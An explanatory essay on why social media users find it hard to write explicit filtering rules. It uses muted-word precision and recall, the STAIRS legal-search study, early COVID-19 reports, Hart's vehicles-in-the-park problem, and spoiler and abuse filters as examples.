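# Why users cannot reliably specify in explicit rules which content they want from a social feed

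## How a feed filter works and how its mistakes are measured

A social media feed is the ordered stream of posts that a platform shows one user. Large platforms mostly build it by predicting, from past behaviour, what that user will click on, watch or answer. They usually add a few controls for adjusting it, such as a list of muted words or a setting for political posts. Many of these controls depend on rules, meaning explicit conditions, written in advance, that show, hide, raise or lower a post. People can generally tell whether a post is worth seeing once it is in front of them, but they have much more trouble writing rules that would select the same posts.

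### From candidate posts to a feed

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Edelson, Haugen and McCoy examined the feeds of Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and YouTube and found much the same pipeline in each. The platform selects candidate posts from everything it hosts, scores each one, and then assembles the feed mostly in order of score, with adjustments for variety and with advertisements added. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) describes an earlier moderation step, which removes categories of post that the platform does not want. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a pool of potentially millions of posts has shrunk to about 500 by the time ranking starts.

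X is the easiest platform to inspect, because it publishes code for its "For You" feed. In the version that X (2026) released in May, the system gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds others that it finds by a similarity search across the whole network. It throws out duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts containing the user's muted words. For whatever is left, a neural network estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking the post, replying to it, and muting its author. The score is a weighted sum:

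Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

Take some invented weights: 1 for a like, 5 for a reply, −20 for muting the author. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a mute scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. Another post has twice the chance of a like (20%) but only a 1% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a mute. It scores 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.05 and lands well below the first. The system then marks down repeated authors, keeps the top scorers and runs a last check for spam, gore and the like. (X has revised the code since. Hutchinson (2026), in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, reported an August update that lets users check their own posts for restrictions.)

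The probabilities in that sum come from what the user did before, not from any statement by the user about what they want. Narayanan explains why in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). Platforms can't use a goal like keeping people happy to decide which post to show at a given moment, but they can observe whether the user clicks on each post. Developers know that engagement is a stand-in for such goals. A platform could ask after each post whether the user liked it, but Edelson, Haugen and McCoy knew of none that did.

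### Where a user's rule can enter

Suppose a user wants no more news about air strikes in their feed. The crudest way to do this is a hard filter, which removes every matching post before ranking, however high it would have scored. Muted words on X and Meta's "Hidden Words" list both work this way. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "steak" in the caption.

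A weight is gentler than a rule that removes posts, because it only changes their order. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes a tool of the same name for building feeds on the social network Bluesky. Each post in a feed has a priority that falls as the post ages, and the user can set weights that raise or lower it. A weight of +2 on posts mentioning "HCI" (human-computer interaction) moves them up, and a negative weight on "strike" would move posts mentioning that word down.

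In practice, ranking a post low enough has much the same effect as removing it: Narayanan cites a figure from Instagram that in 2016 users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Rules that rank posts and rules that remove them can both work only on posts that the gathering step has already collected. A user who asks for more local news can get only what is in the candidate pool, unless they can also change where the candidates come from, for instance by following different accounts.

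Users can tell a filter what to do by writing conditions, labelling examples or writing prompts. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared these three methods. Each can produce a classifier, a program that sorts posts into classes such as "keep" and "remove".

With rules, the user writes the condition for hiding a post. In the tool Wang and colleagues built, a rule could require words from two lists at once and include an exception, so our user might hide posts with "strike" unless they also contain "union" or "pitcher". The user can see which word caused a post to be hidden, but has to think of the words.

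With labelling, the user marks posts "keep" or "remove", and a program learns to tell the two groups apart. To save the user effort, the program in the study repeatedly selected the comments whose classification was least certain, those with a predicted chance of removal near one half, for the user to label. The user never has to explain why a post should go, so the program has to infer the reason and can get it wrong. For example, fifty removed posts about air strikes might teach it to remove news about the countries where the strikes happened.

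A prompt is an instruction in ordinary language that a language model applies to each post, such as "Hide news about air strikes, but keep labour disputes and baseball." This wording distinguishes the different meanings of "strike", and prompts did best overall in the experiment. But a prompt does not settle what the user wants in every case. A photograph of a rebuilt school, a fundraiser for a hospital or a review of a war film might or might not count as news about air strikes, and the user probably hadn't thought about any of them when writing the prompt.

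### Counting the mistakes

The simplest rule, and the one most people would try first, is to mute the word "strike". Precision and recall measure how well it works. Precision is the share of hidden posts that the user would also have chosen to hide. Recall is the share of posts the user would have chosen to hide that the filter catches.

Precision = posts picked out by both filter and user ÷ all posts picked out by the filter

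Recall = posts picked out by both filter and user ÷ all posts the user would have picked out

In this example, the filter hides the posts it picks out. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate posts in a week and 40 are about air strikes. Twenty-four of those contain the word "strike", and the other 16 refer to a bombing, a missile, or "what happened last night". The word also appears in 25 posts about labour disputes and 11 about baseball.

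| | About air strikes | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by the filter | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Left in the feed | 16 | 924 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is 24 ÷ 60, or 40%, and recall is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. The user did not object to 36 of the 60 posts the filter hides, and 16 of the 40 unwanted posts still get through.

Accuracy alone would make this filter look much better than it is. It makes the right decision on 948 posts out of 1,000, but a filter that hid nothing would be right on 960. Wang and colleagues reported precision and recall alongside accuracy partly because their participants wanted to keep more comments than they wanted to remove.

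The obvious fixes mostly improve either precision or recall while lowering the other. If the user mutes only the phrase "air strike", the filter might hide 15 posts, all of them correctly. Precision is now 100%, but recall has dropped to 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. Adding "bombing", "missile" and "raid" to the original list instead might catch 36 of the 40 unwanted posts but hide 120 posts in total, because these words also appear in posts about police raids and comedians bombing on stage. Recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%. Exceptions can help, but they introduce new errors. Adding "unless the post contains 'union'" restores many posts about labour disputes, but it also lets through every post in which the European Union condemns an air strike.

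The user objected to a kind of news in which the muted word often appears, not to the word itself. A machine acts on what somebody wrote, which may differ from what they meant. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, call this the specification problem. Muting a word is a small and usually harmless example of it.

### The mistakes that nobody sees

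The user in the example sees only the middle row of the table. The 16 air-strike posts that the filter missed annoy the user, and each one gives them another word to mute. The user doesn't see the 36 posts about pay claims and baseball that the filter hid by mistake, and a fan who notices fewer posts about the team may just suppose that it has been a quiet week. The user can't work out precision or recall either, because both calculations need the 24 posts that the filter hid correctly, which are also out of sight. Edelson (2025) writes in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* that platforms conceal nearly everything about their feeds except the final output. That output doesn't include the hidden posts a user would need to check a filter.

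This probably leads users to add words after every visible failure and rarely remove any. PILOT is designed to allow for this imbalance. When it matches posts by meaning, it requires a closer match to exclude a post than to include one, because an over-broad exclusion "silently removes content" while the results of an over-broad inclusion stay visible.

If a filter instead chooses what to show, as a search does, users see its wrong picks but not the items it missed, so low recall can go unnoticed. The classic demonstration is forty years old and comes from a lawsuit.

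### Forty thousand documents and two lawyers

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) reports a test of STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, which a company's lawyers were using to defend a large case. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into searches. The lawyers graded the results, and the paralegals revised each search until the lawyer concerned stated in writing that it had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum the lawyers had set as essential to the defence.

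Measuring precision was easy because the lawyers had graded everything the searches found. To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain relevant documents, and had the lawyers grade those without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests for which they calculated both figures, precision averaged 79% and recall averaged 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The recall figures are upper limits, because the estimates left out relevant documents outside the sampled parts.

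So the lawyers believed they had found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found only about a fifth. The paralegals do not seem to have been the cause. On five requests the lawyer repeated the paralegals' search, and recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. That difference was too small to be statistically significant in so few trials.

The trouble was that documents used different words for the same thing. One request concerned an accident, and the search used that word along with some relevant names. People critical of what had happened did call it an accident, but those who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting opened with somebody observing that everyone knew why they were there. Another search used the phrase "trap correction". Blair and Maron found the same device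 called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system" and the "Roman circle method" in other documents, and the "air truck" in papers from another city. They gave up after more than 40 hours of searching, with no reason to think they had found every name. Salton (1986), whose earlier experiments had been more favourable to automatic text search, noted that STAIRS users could attach lists of synonyms to their search words. Users would still have had to think of terms such as "air truck" to include them.

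Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. Some single words brought back over 10,000 documents, so searchers required two or more words to appear together. Such a search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains each word. In Blair and Maron's example, these chances are 0.6 and 0.7 for the first word and 0.5 and 0.6 for the second. Their product is 0.126, so the search finds about one relevant document in eight. With five required words and a chance of 0.7 at every step, the result is 0.7¹⁰, or under 3%. This calculation assumes that the words occur independently. Related words tend to appear together, so the share found would still fall as words are added, but less steeply.

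This may apply to some feed filters more than others. STAIRS could match only strings of characters, as a list of muted words does, but a present-day language model might well work out from the minutes what the meeting was about. The effect of a miss also differs, because somebody who mutes "strike" will see the posts the filter failed to catch, whereas the lawyers had no occasion to see the documents they had missed.

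The lawyers knew what they wanted. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents several times in a blind test, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. They had been on the case from the beginning and could recognise a relevant document when they read it, but they could not list in advance the words it would contain.

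## Trying to write a rule for "important news"

The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study knew what they were looking for and lacked only the words for it. Someone who asks for "only important news" may also lack a clear idea of what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives "important news" as an example of what people say when they try to describe the feed they want. People use the phrase because it comes easily to mind, often before they have worked out what they mean by it.

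Suppose a user tries to write a rule for "important news". One test is whether the rule would have shown them the first reports of COVID-19 at the end of 2019 while keeping out what they consider clutter. Nobody could have listed the disease by name beforehand, because it didn't have one yet.

### The reports from Wuhan

On the evening of 30 December 2019, a Wuhan health agency's notice about "pneumonia of unknown cause" was circulating on the Chinese internet. According to AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?*, a contact then emailed Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist in New York, a link to a forum post that read in part "Unexplained pneumonia???". Pollack, the deputy editor of ProMED, a volunteer-led service that reports disease outbreaks, began preparing an alert. Four hours later HealthMap, an automated system in Boston that scans news and social media, sent a short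 alert. ProMED's fuller one followed about half an hour after that.

ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) reported 27 cases, seven of them critical, but gave no cause. A World Health Organization notice published on 5 January (WHO, 2020) put the number of patients at 44. *Risk assessment* (2020), from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), records that China announced on 9 January that a new coronavirus was the cause. For about ten days, the reports described an illness that nobody had officially identified.

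### Four attempts at a rule

The user starts with a list of six words ("war", "earthquake", "election", "outbreak", "virus" and "SARS"). This list would have caught ProMED's first post, which passes on rumours that the illness was SARS and quotes an online encyclopedia on the SARS virus. It would have missed the WHO notice, which contains none of the six words. Adding "pandemic" would have caught the notice, but only because the word happens to appear in the title of a guideline listed at the foot of the page. The word "war" also lets in news of a supermarket price war over Christmas turkeys. *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2020), a ProMED update from 5 January, is relevant, but it matches "SARS" because its heading says that doctors had ruled SARS out.

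SARS also had no name when it was first reported. ProMED's first Wuhan post links to its 2003 coverage, where the earliest heading, from 10 February, is "Pneumonia – China (Guangdong)". The words "severe acute respiratory syndrome" appear in the headings only from 15 March. The obvious fix after Wuhan, adding "undiagnosed pneumonia" to the list, would also have flagged an outbreak among children in November 2023. ProMED used the same words for that outbreak, as Greek City Times (2023) reported, but it did not lead to a pandemic.

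A topic filter acts on what a post is about, whatever words it uses, but it can still hide important news or let through too much else. A user might pick politics, war, the economy and natural disasters, and leave out health because most of the health posts they see are about sleep and gut bacteria. The filter would then hide every report from Wuhan. Adding health would show those reports, but also the posts about sleep and gut bacteria. A narrower topic, infectious disease, would show the Wuhan reports along with regular routine updates. On 26 December, for example, ProMED published its seventy-sixth numbered post of the year on MERS, a coronavirus disease found mostly in the Middle East, and that post was partly about a vaccine trial.

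Next the user tries a list of trusted accounts, made up of WHO, the BBC, Reuters and *The Times*. This would hide the forum post that set Pollack to work, since hardly anyone in Leeds would have listed a Chinese discussion forum. It would still show plenty of clutter. *What is news?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2016) classified the lead stories on the front and right-hand news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014. Of the 112 stories from *The Times*, 38 had an element of entertainment, a category that included showbusiness, animals and human interest.

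Instead of listing topics, a user might write a rule to show news that affects many people. ECDC's *Threat Assessment Brief* (2020) counted 59 cases of what became known as COVID-19 by 5 January, with no deaths and no cases outside Wuhan, a city of more than 11 million. The rule would have hidden these early reports of the year's biggest story, but it would show news of a messaging app's new logo because a billion people would see the logo.

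### Why the patches do not run out

Changing "affects" to "could affect" makes the rule cover the Wuhan outbreak, but also every cluster of unexplained illness and every asteroid with a tiny chance of hitting the Earth. The user then has to say that the risk must be "serious" or "credible", and somebody has to decide which risks qualify. HealthMap's software scored the Wuhan alert 3 out of 5 for seriousness. According to AP, the people who ran the software took days to recognise how much the alert mattered.

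The ProMED moderator was quicker, and seems to have relied more on memory than on any definition. The moderator had handled posts about SARS and MERS, and wrote that the activity on social media was "very reminiscent" of the first rumours about SARS. In the same comment, the moderator listed other illnesses that doctors might or might not have ruled out, including influenza, plague and legionellosis.

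This test is too harsh because it relies on hindsight. Nobody knew on 31 December what the cluster would become, and 3 out of 5 may have been a sensible score for 27 cases. Plenty of people in Leeds would have scrolled past the report even if their feed had shown it, so judging the post would have been no easier for them than writing the rule.

Even complete knowledge of an event wouldn't settle whether it is important news, because that also depends on the reader and on what else happened that day. A burst water main in Leeds matters to our user and to almost nobody in Lisbon. The closure of the Wuhan seafood market stops being news to somebody who has already read about it four times. A train derailment without injuries might lead the news on a quiet Sunday but deserve no space on the day of a general election.

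The user can write some of this down. "Within 20 miles of Leeds" works as a condition, though the user would have to change it if their mother moved to Hull. A platform could also hide stories that the user has already read. Comparing a story with the rest of the day's news is harder, because each of the four rules above tests only one post at a time.

### What editors' choices have in common

The one advantage of the list of trusted sources was that it let editors judge which news was important. If editors follow rules, the user could copy them. Researchers have been looking for those rules for sixty years.

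*The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) proposes twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, including its size, the clarity of its meaning, its cultural closeness to the reader, its unexpectedness, whether it involves powerful countries or people, and whether it is bad. Another factor is "composition", which means that an editor who has only foreign news will run a minor domestic item that would not normally get in.

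To show how the factors might combine, Galtung and Ruge gave an event one point for each factor it has and supposed that it needs six points to become news. The number of ways to score exactly six is

12! ÷ (6! × 6!) = 924

If a story needs at least six of the twelve factors, 2,510 of the 4,096 possible combinations pass. Two stories can both pass without sharing a factor, one with the first six and the other with the last six, so no short rule about what news has in common would cover them both.

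On a rough scoring, ProMED's report of 30 December would probably have scored too low to count as important news. It was bad news and unexpected, and perhaps China counts as a powerful country. But it concerned 27 unnamed patients, its meaning was unclear, and it came from a city unfamiliar to many British readers. Somebody else might well reach a different total, because each point depends on how they interpret a word such as "unexpected" or "powerful".

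The factors also lack a common scale. A bigger dam gets more coverage than a smaller one, and a more violent murder gets bigger headlines than a less violent one. As Galtung and Ruge point out, these comparisons don't show how the dam compares with the murder, and an editor with room for one more story has to choose between them.

Galtung and Ruge took their evidence from 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus in four Norwegian newspapers. Because the cuttings were all published stories, they could check whether published stories had the expected features, but not whether the stories that editors turned down had them too. They acknowledged that the proper test would be to watch journalists at work.

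In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) tried the twelve factors on three British dailies and came up with a list of ten. Their later study of 711 stories ended with fifteen. The additions included conflict, exclusivity and "shareability", which they found hard to define. Bad news was the most common ingredient, present in 442 stories, but some stories were both good and bad news, such as one about Britain barring an American who gave lessons in misogyny. Both researchers had worked as journalists and both read every story, but they still had to talk over disagreements about which items on the list applied before they reached a consensus.

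Journalists asked to define news sometimes reply "I know it when I see it" or, when pressed, "It just is!". Harcup and O'Neill grant that there will always be some truth in the second answer. Harcup later wrote in *The Value of News Values* that news values are more accurately lists of factors or components. Such a list is useful to a press officer who wants coverage, but it doesn't determine which of two stories with the same components an editor or a feed should run.

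### Vehicles in the park

Replacing "many people" with a number could make the rule less vague, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that fixes of this kind solve only part of the problem. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains his distinction between vagueness and "open texture". "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them loosely, and a more accurate rule can fix that. "Gold" is not vague, but suppose somebody discovers a substance that passes every chemical test for gold and also gives off a new kind of radiation. Past use of the word does not decide whether this substance is gold. Waismann called this open texture, and thought that no definition could remove it because nobody can foresee every possible source of doubt.

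The user's threshold of "at least 1,000 cases" has the same weakness, because the count depends on how a case is defined. ProMED's first post gives the definition Wuhan was using, which required a fever of at least 38°C, a scan showing pneumonia or acute respiratory distress, a low or normal white cell count early on, and no marked improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. People were later found to have the virus without any symptoms. The Wuhan definition excluded them, although anyone counting how far the virus had spread would need to include them. Nita Madhav, who ran the disease-monitoring firm Metabiota, told AP that text-scanning programs could also make mistakes because some agencies reported new cases and others cumulative ones.

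The term *open texture* can end up being used for any kind of uncertainty. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for failing to separate questions about what a word means from questions about what people know. The Wuhan reports raised both. Nobody knew yet whether the disease would spread, but people would find out by waiting. Waiting would not settle whether a carrier without symptoms counts as a case, because that depends on what the count is for.

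The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car are doubtful cases. Hart gives two reasons why nobody can settle all such cases beforehand. Lawmakers don't know everything that people will bring to the park, and so they have not fully decided what they want. They had decided that quiet was worth more than letting people drive through, but not whether it was worth more than a child's fun in a toy car, because that question had not come up. When it does, they have to choose, which makes their aim more definite.

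If Hart's account carries over to feeds, the user in Leeds may have no preference about a small, distant outbreak of unexplained pneumonia until they see the post. In that case, rewording the rule would not help, because the user has not yet decided what they want. The lawyers in the STAIRS case did not have this problem.

More exact wording can even make a rule worse. Notes from Pomona College describe hypothetical judges who notice that every vehicle in past cases had four wheels, moved under its own power and normally ran on land, and who then define "vehicle" by those features. Under that definition, a ban on vehicles in the park allows helicopters to land but keeps out large battery-powered toy cars. Hart observes that adding a second rule to explain the first gives only limited help, because the second rule also uses general words that need interpreting.

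*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) describes the 1958 debate between Hart and the legal scholar Lon Fuller. Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases surrounded by uncertain ones, while Fuller argued that the words of a rule can never settle a case on their own. Hart's milder view is enough to explain why users struggle to write a rule for "important news", and it fits better with the fact that some filters work. For example, a rule that hides one named account is seldom unclear.

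The programmer David Turner later made the park rule into an online game to show why content moderation is hard. Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, found that 36,902 players had given 9,432 different sets of answers, and that only 11.7% of players had given the most popular set. Some of this variation comes from comparing whole sets of answers. If a game had twenty questions and nine players in ten gave the same answer to each, independently of their other answers, only 12% would give the majority answer to all twenty (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The second and third most popular sets differed only on a question about a broken Second World War tank in a memorial.

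One commenter found every answer "crystal-clear" and thought the sign's intent obvious. The answers may be that clear to each player individually. A user who writes a rule for their own feed doesn't have to agree with 36,902 strangers, but they need the program that applies the rule to read it as they would.

### Where a vague rule is good enough

Most of these problems matter little to someone who just wants a better feed. Shapiro and Roberts note that people make a term "precise enough for whatever purposes are at hand" and stop there. Our user can scroll past the turkey price war in a second. If their filter had hidden the WHO notice on 5 January, they would have heard about the virus from many other sources by the end of the month. Even a poor word list could improve the feed if it removes a lot of clutter and the user has other ways to hear the news. A missed outbreak is much more serious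 for a disease-monitoring service, and Madhav told AP that there was "still a bit of human in the loop".

Hart also describes where fixed rules work well. The law can ban killing outright because very few circumstances change how people judge a killing, and lawmakers can list most of those, such as self-defence. Fixed rules suit some posts for the same reason. An official flood warning for the user's street is worth showing whatever its tone, length or place in the day's news, so "always show flood warnings for my postcode" is a good rule. Our user could write two or three such rules and use a loose instruction for everything else.

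To call a rule for important news "good enough", someone has to know that its mistakes do little harm, but users can only guess how much they lose by missing the posts the filter has hidden.

### Two sentences about "unbiased news"

Popowski and colleagues give an example of how a rule grows as someone refines it. A participant in their study asked for "unbiased news" and added in a second sentence that the stories should be reliable, well sourced and free of misrepresentation. An interview with a language model expanded those two sentences into a specification with five scoring bands and a list of penalties. The table gives a selection from each part.

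| Score | Examples of what belongs there | Wording that still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | Verified facts about US politics in two to four sentences, with brief background and a link | "reputable source", "non-alarmist tone" |
| 0.5–0.7 | Facts and a link, but little background | "slightly dense", "less context than ideal" |
| 0.3–0.5 | An accurate summary that names its source without linking to it | "likely affects the US" |
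| 0.1–0.2 | A factual headline with no link or context | "calm wording" |
| 0 | Debunked claims, rumours presented as fact, pure opinion | "cherry-picked", "misleading" |
| Penalty | Partisan framing, capital letters, a missing link, too much detail | "partisan", "too many specifics" |

The interview settled some things that the two sentences had left open. For example, the feed is now about the United States, and a post without a link can still get in. A simple program could check several of the conditions, such as the number of sentences, the presence of a link and whether a post is written in capitals. But the opening line still contains the word "unbiased", and most of the other conditions need a reader who already has a fair idea of what the user would call sensational or partisan.

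The scoring is also ambiguous. A score of 0.5 falls in two bands. The second band is for posts that meet the "essential requirements", but no requirement is marked as essential. A post with facts, a link and little background belongs between 0.5 and 0.7, but the penalties also apply to posts with too little background, and their size isn't specified. A language model can apply these rules by guessing what is missing, and its guesses may often be good. Of the participants who went through the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% were neutral.

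The WHO notice of 5 January 2020 would be hard to score under this specification. Its sober tone, official source and openness about what was still unknown count in its favour. But the specification penalises foreign news with no clear relevance to the United States, and gives 0.3 to 0.5 to a post that reports a foreign development likely to affect the country but doesn't explain how. No cases had been reported outside Wuhan by then, so the score would depend on how likely the reader thought the illness was to reach America.

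## Muted words against television spoilers and abusive comments

Many people who mute words know specifically what they want to hide. A viewer may want to avoid learning how last night's episode ends until they have watched it, and someone who gets insults may want to stop reading them. X and other platforms give both of them the same tool, a list of words that hides any post containing one of them.

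Twitter (now X) introduced muted words to deal with insults. Fortune (2016) reported that users could block tweets directed at them that contained certain words, such as slurs. At first this covered only notifications, and Twitter warned users that the same tweets would still appear in their timeline and in search. Quartz's *The hidden benefit of Twitter's hate-speech controls* reported that television viewers began using the tool to avoid spoilers after an update in March 2017. A product manager told Quartz that this was a "fortunate byproduct".

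### How muted words match text

A keyword filter hides posts that contain a listed word, but platforms differ on what counts as a match. Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, matches the listed characters anywhere in a post. If a vegetarian mutes "ham", the filter also hides posts that mention Birmingham, hamsters or shame. Mastodon's "whole word" option prevents this, but then the filter doesn't hide posts that say "hams".

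X compares words instead of characters. According to documentation of its feed code on Mintlify, the filter splits both the muted phrase and the post into tokens, usually words, and drops the post if the phrase's tokens appear in it. Muting "ham" should therefore not hide posts that mention Birmingham. X's *How to use advanced muting options* explains that capitalization makes no difference and that muting "unicorn" also mutes "#unicorn".

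| | X | Mastodon |
|---|---|---|
| Where the filter looks for the word | The text of the post | The text, content warning, image descriptions and poll options |
| Where it can hide posts | Home timeline, notifications and replies | Home feed and lists, notifications, public timelines, conversations and profiles |
| How long it lasts | 24 hours, 7 days, 30 days or forever (the default) | Until a date the user sets, or forever |
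| How to get hidden posts back | No review screen in the help page | Turn the filter off, unless it is set to "hide completely" |

In the code on Mintlify, the filter checks only the post's text, so no list of muted words would block a photograph of a character's funeral. X also exempts phone notifications that a user has requested for a particular account, so a fan who gets alerts from a programme's official account will still get them even if they contain muted words.

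The last row of the table affects whether users can find out what a filter did. ADL's *Keyword Muting & Hiding*, a guide from an American anti-hate organisation, noted in 2022 that neither Twitter nor Instagram let users review what their muted words had hidden. Mastodon normally hides posts in the user's app, so they reappear when the user switches the filter off. Mastodon's *FilterResult* describes the data its servers send to the app, including which filter and keyword matched, so an app can show a user that "ham" hid the post about Birmingham.

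### A plot the viewer doesn't know yet

A viewer who is a day behind on the zombie drama *The Walking Dead* might want to hide posts revealing that Glenn dies, but they can't write that rule without already knowing that he dies. The lawyers who searched with STAIRS could have found better search words by reading more documents, but a viewer who reads more posts to find words to mute might see the spoiler they are trying to avoid.

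Viewers who want to avoid a spoiler have to mute words that are likely to appear in posts about it. Muting the programme's title wouldn't hide "RIP, Glenn". Muting the characters' names as well would hide that post, but also news of the actress Glenn Close. Neither would hide "I can't believe they killed him". When Dan, Feng and Davison tried to collect posts about television, searching for the titles *Lost* and *Survivor* brought back many posts about other things. Muting "lost" would similarly hide posts about lost cats.

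Golbeck (2012) tested this kind of filter in *The twitter mute button*, four years before Twitter offered one. The pilot experiment covered tweets about three broadcasts: a 2009 American football play-off, the 2010 mid-season finale of *Glee*, and the 2010 season premiere of *24*. The filter matched the names of actors or players (*Reaction or Speculation*, 2021). Recall was above 98%, but some spoilers still got through, and Golbeck described precision as "extremely poor" in the abstract (CHI 2012 programme, *Tweet, Tweet, Tweet!*, 2012).

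A recall of 98% sounds close to perfect, but a single spoiler is enough to ruin an episode. If a filter catches each spoiler with a probability of 0.98, and 50 of them are on their way to the viewer's feed, the chance that it catches all 50 is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So if the filter's misses are independent, the viewer has nearly a two in three chance of finding out what happened. The misses probably aren't independent, because people copy each other's phrases, but the viewer of a popular programme still needs a filter that misses almost nothing.

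### A detector that learned from spoilers

A year later, Jeon, Kim and Yu, in *Don't Be Spoiled by Your Friends*, compared a keyword filter with a program that learned from examples. They collected 176,426 tweets about one season of *Dancing with the Stars*, an American contest in which couples are voted off, and identified 5,618 spoilers by hand. Their detector used four clues: the names in the tweet, its verbs, whether it read like a news headline or linked to a page, and its tense. Verbs such as "eliminated" and "wins" were common in spoilers, while "love" and "watch" were common in other tweets. Tense helps distinguish a result ("she survived") from a hope ("she will survive").

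The detector had a recall of 77% and a precision of 80%. The keyword filter, which Jeon and colleagues built from names and common verbs, had higher recall but a precision of only about 4%. That is hardly better than hiding tweets at random, which would have a precision of 3.2%, the share of spoilers in the collection. With that recall and precision, the filter must have hidden more than 100,000 of the 176,426 tweets.

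The gap between the two methods is probably smaller than it looks, because the 80% doesn't seem to come from the full collection. In another test, Jeon and colleagues gave the detector only the tense of each tweet. They had counted 83 tweets in the future tense among the spoilers and 13,619 among the rest. The recall they report for this test, 98.5%, is what you get by calling every tweet a spoiler unless it is in the future tense. On the full collection, that rule would pick out 5,535 spoilers and 157,189 other tweets, for a precision of

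5,535 ÷ (5,535 + 157,189) ≈ 3.4%

They report 52%, which is about what the rule would score on a balanced test, with equal numbers of spoilers and other tweets. If the 80% also comes from a balanced test, the full detector's precision on the whole collection would be about 12%. It would still be roughly three times as precise as the keyword filter, but it would hide seven or eight harmless tweets for every spoiler it caught.

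Jeon and colleagues called the keyword method impractical because of its low F-score, which averages precision and recall with equal weight. A viewer might not weigh them equally. If ten spoilers are posted, a detector with 77% recall has about a 7% chance of stopping them all (0.77¹⁰), compared with 82% for a filter with 98% recall. Someone who badly wants to be surprised and doesn't mind missing other posts might sensibly choose the filter that hides nearly everything.

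The detector also needed thousands of spoilers that somebody had already labelled. This is a bigger problem for a drama than for a weekly contest, where somebody always gets voted off and the list of contestants is public. Wan, Misra and colleagues (2019) studied a large collection of book reviews in *Fine-Grained Spoiler Detection from Large-Scale Review Corpora* and found that the language of spoilers tends to be specific to each book. A list of words that worked for one story would therefore be of limited use for the next.

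Both experiments are now dated. *Spoiler in a Textstack* (2021) traces the field's move from keyword matching to neural networks. A present-day language model could probably recognise "I can't believe they killed him" as a likely spoiler, but it would still need information about how far the viewer had watched. "Glenn dies" is a guess when posted before the broadcast but a spoiler afterwards, and a model whose training ended last month cannot distinguish the two from the words alone.

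One explicit rule does handle spoilers. *Reaction or Speculation* points out that, with reliable timestamps, a filter could compare when a post was written with when each episode aired. A viewer who has finished episode four could read everything people wrote about the series before episode five aired, including the wrong theories, and only leaks would give away what happens next. The filter still has to work out which posts are about the series, but the viewer no longer has to guess which words go with an event they haven't seen.

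Without such a rule, the viewer must choose between muting every mention of the programme and risking a spoiler. An expiry date makes muting everything much easier to accept. A 24-hour mute on the title and all the main characters might have terrible precision, but the viewer misses only one evening's chat about zombies and a little news about Glenn Close. On Mastodon, they can then turn the filter off and read what they missed. The same list would work badly for somebody two seasons behind, who might need to keep it for months.

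### The same words from different people

People who mute words because of abuse often can't use a short expiry date, because the abuse doesn't stop after the broadcast. They know some of the words that abusive people use, but other people use those words too, so muting them can also hide posts that aren't abusive.

In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 active social media users for about 80 minutes each. Participants tried controls on a website with a made-up feed of 30 real tweets, ranging from harmless to extremely toxic. The controls were a word filter, an on/off switch for "toxicity", and two sliders. Participants explained what they were doing as they switched between the settings and the feed to see what had changed.

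Participants generally understood the word filter at once, but many didn't like what it would do. A student in Australia said that people there use one of the strongest English swear words all the time, usually without meaning any harm. Another participant pointed out that the same sentence can be body shaming in one setting and a compliment in another. Some worried about slurs that a minority has reclaimed. A gay man may be happy for his friends to use a word that he would hate to hear from a stranger, but a word filter would hide it in both cases. He could exempt accounts he follows if the platform allowed it. X offers something similar for notifications, where users can limit a muted word to people they don't follow.

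One woman also said she felt very uncomfortable typing a racial slur into the filter, even though she was doing it to avoid seeing the word. She thought it would be a lot of work to come up with every word that might offend her. Another participant doubted that he could do it at all, because "you might just not be aware of what you do not want". This is a deeper problem than forgetting a synonym, and closer to that of Hart's lawmakers, who had not yet decided whether their rule covered the toy car.

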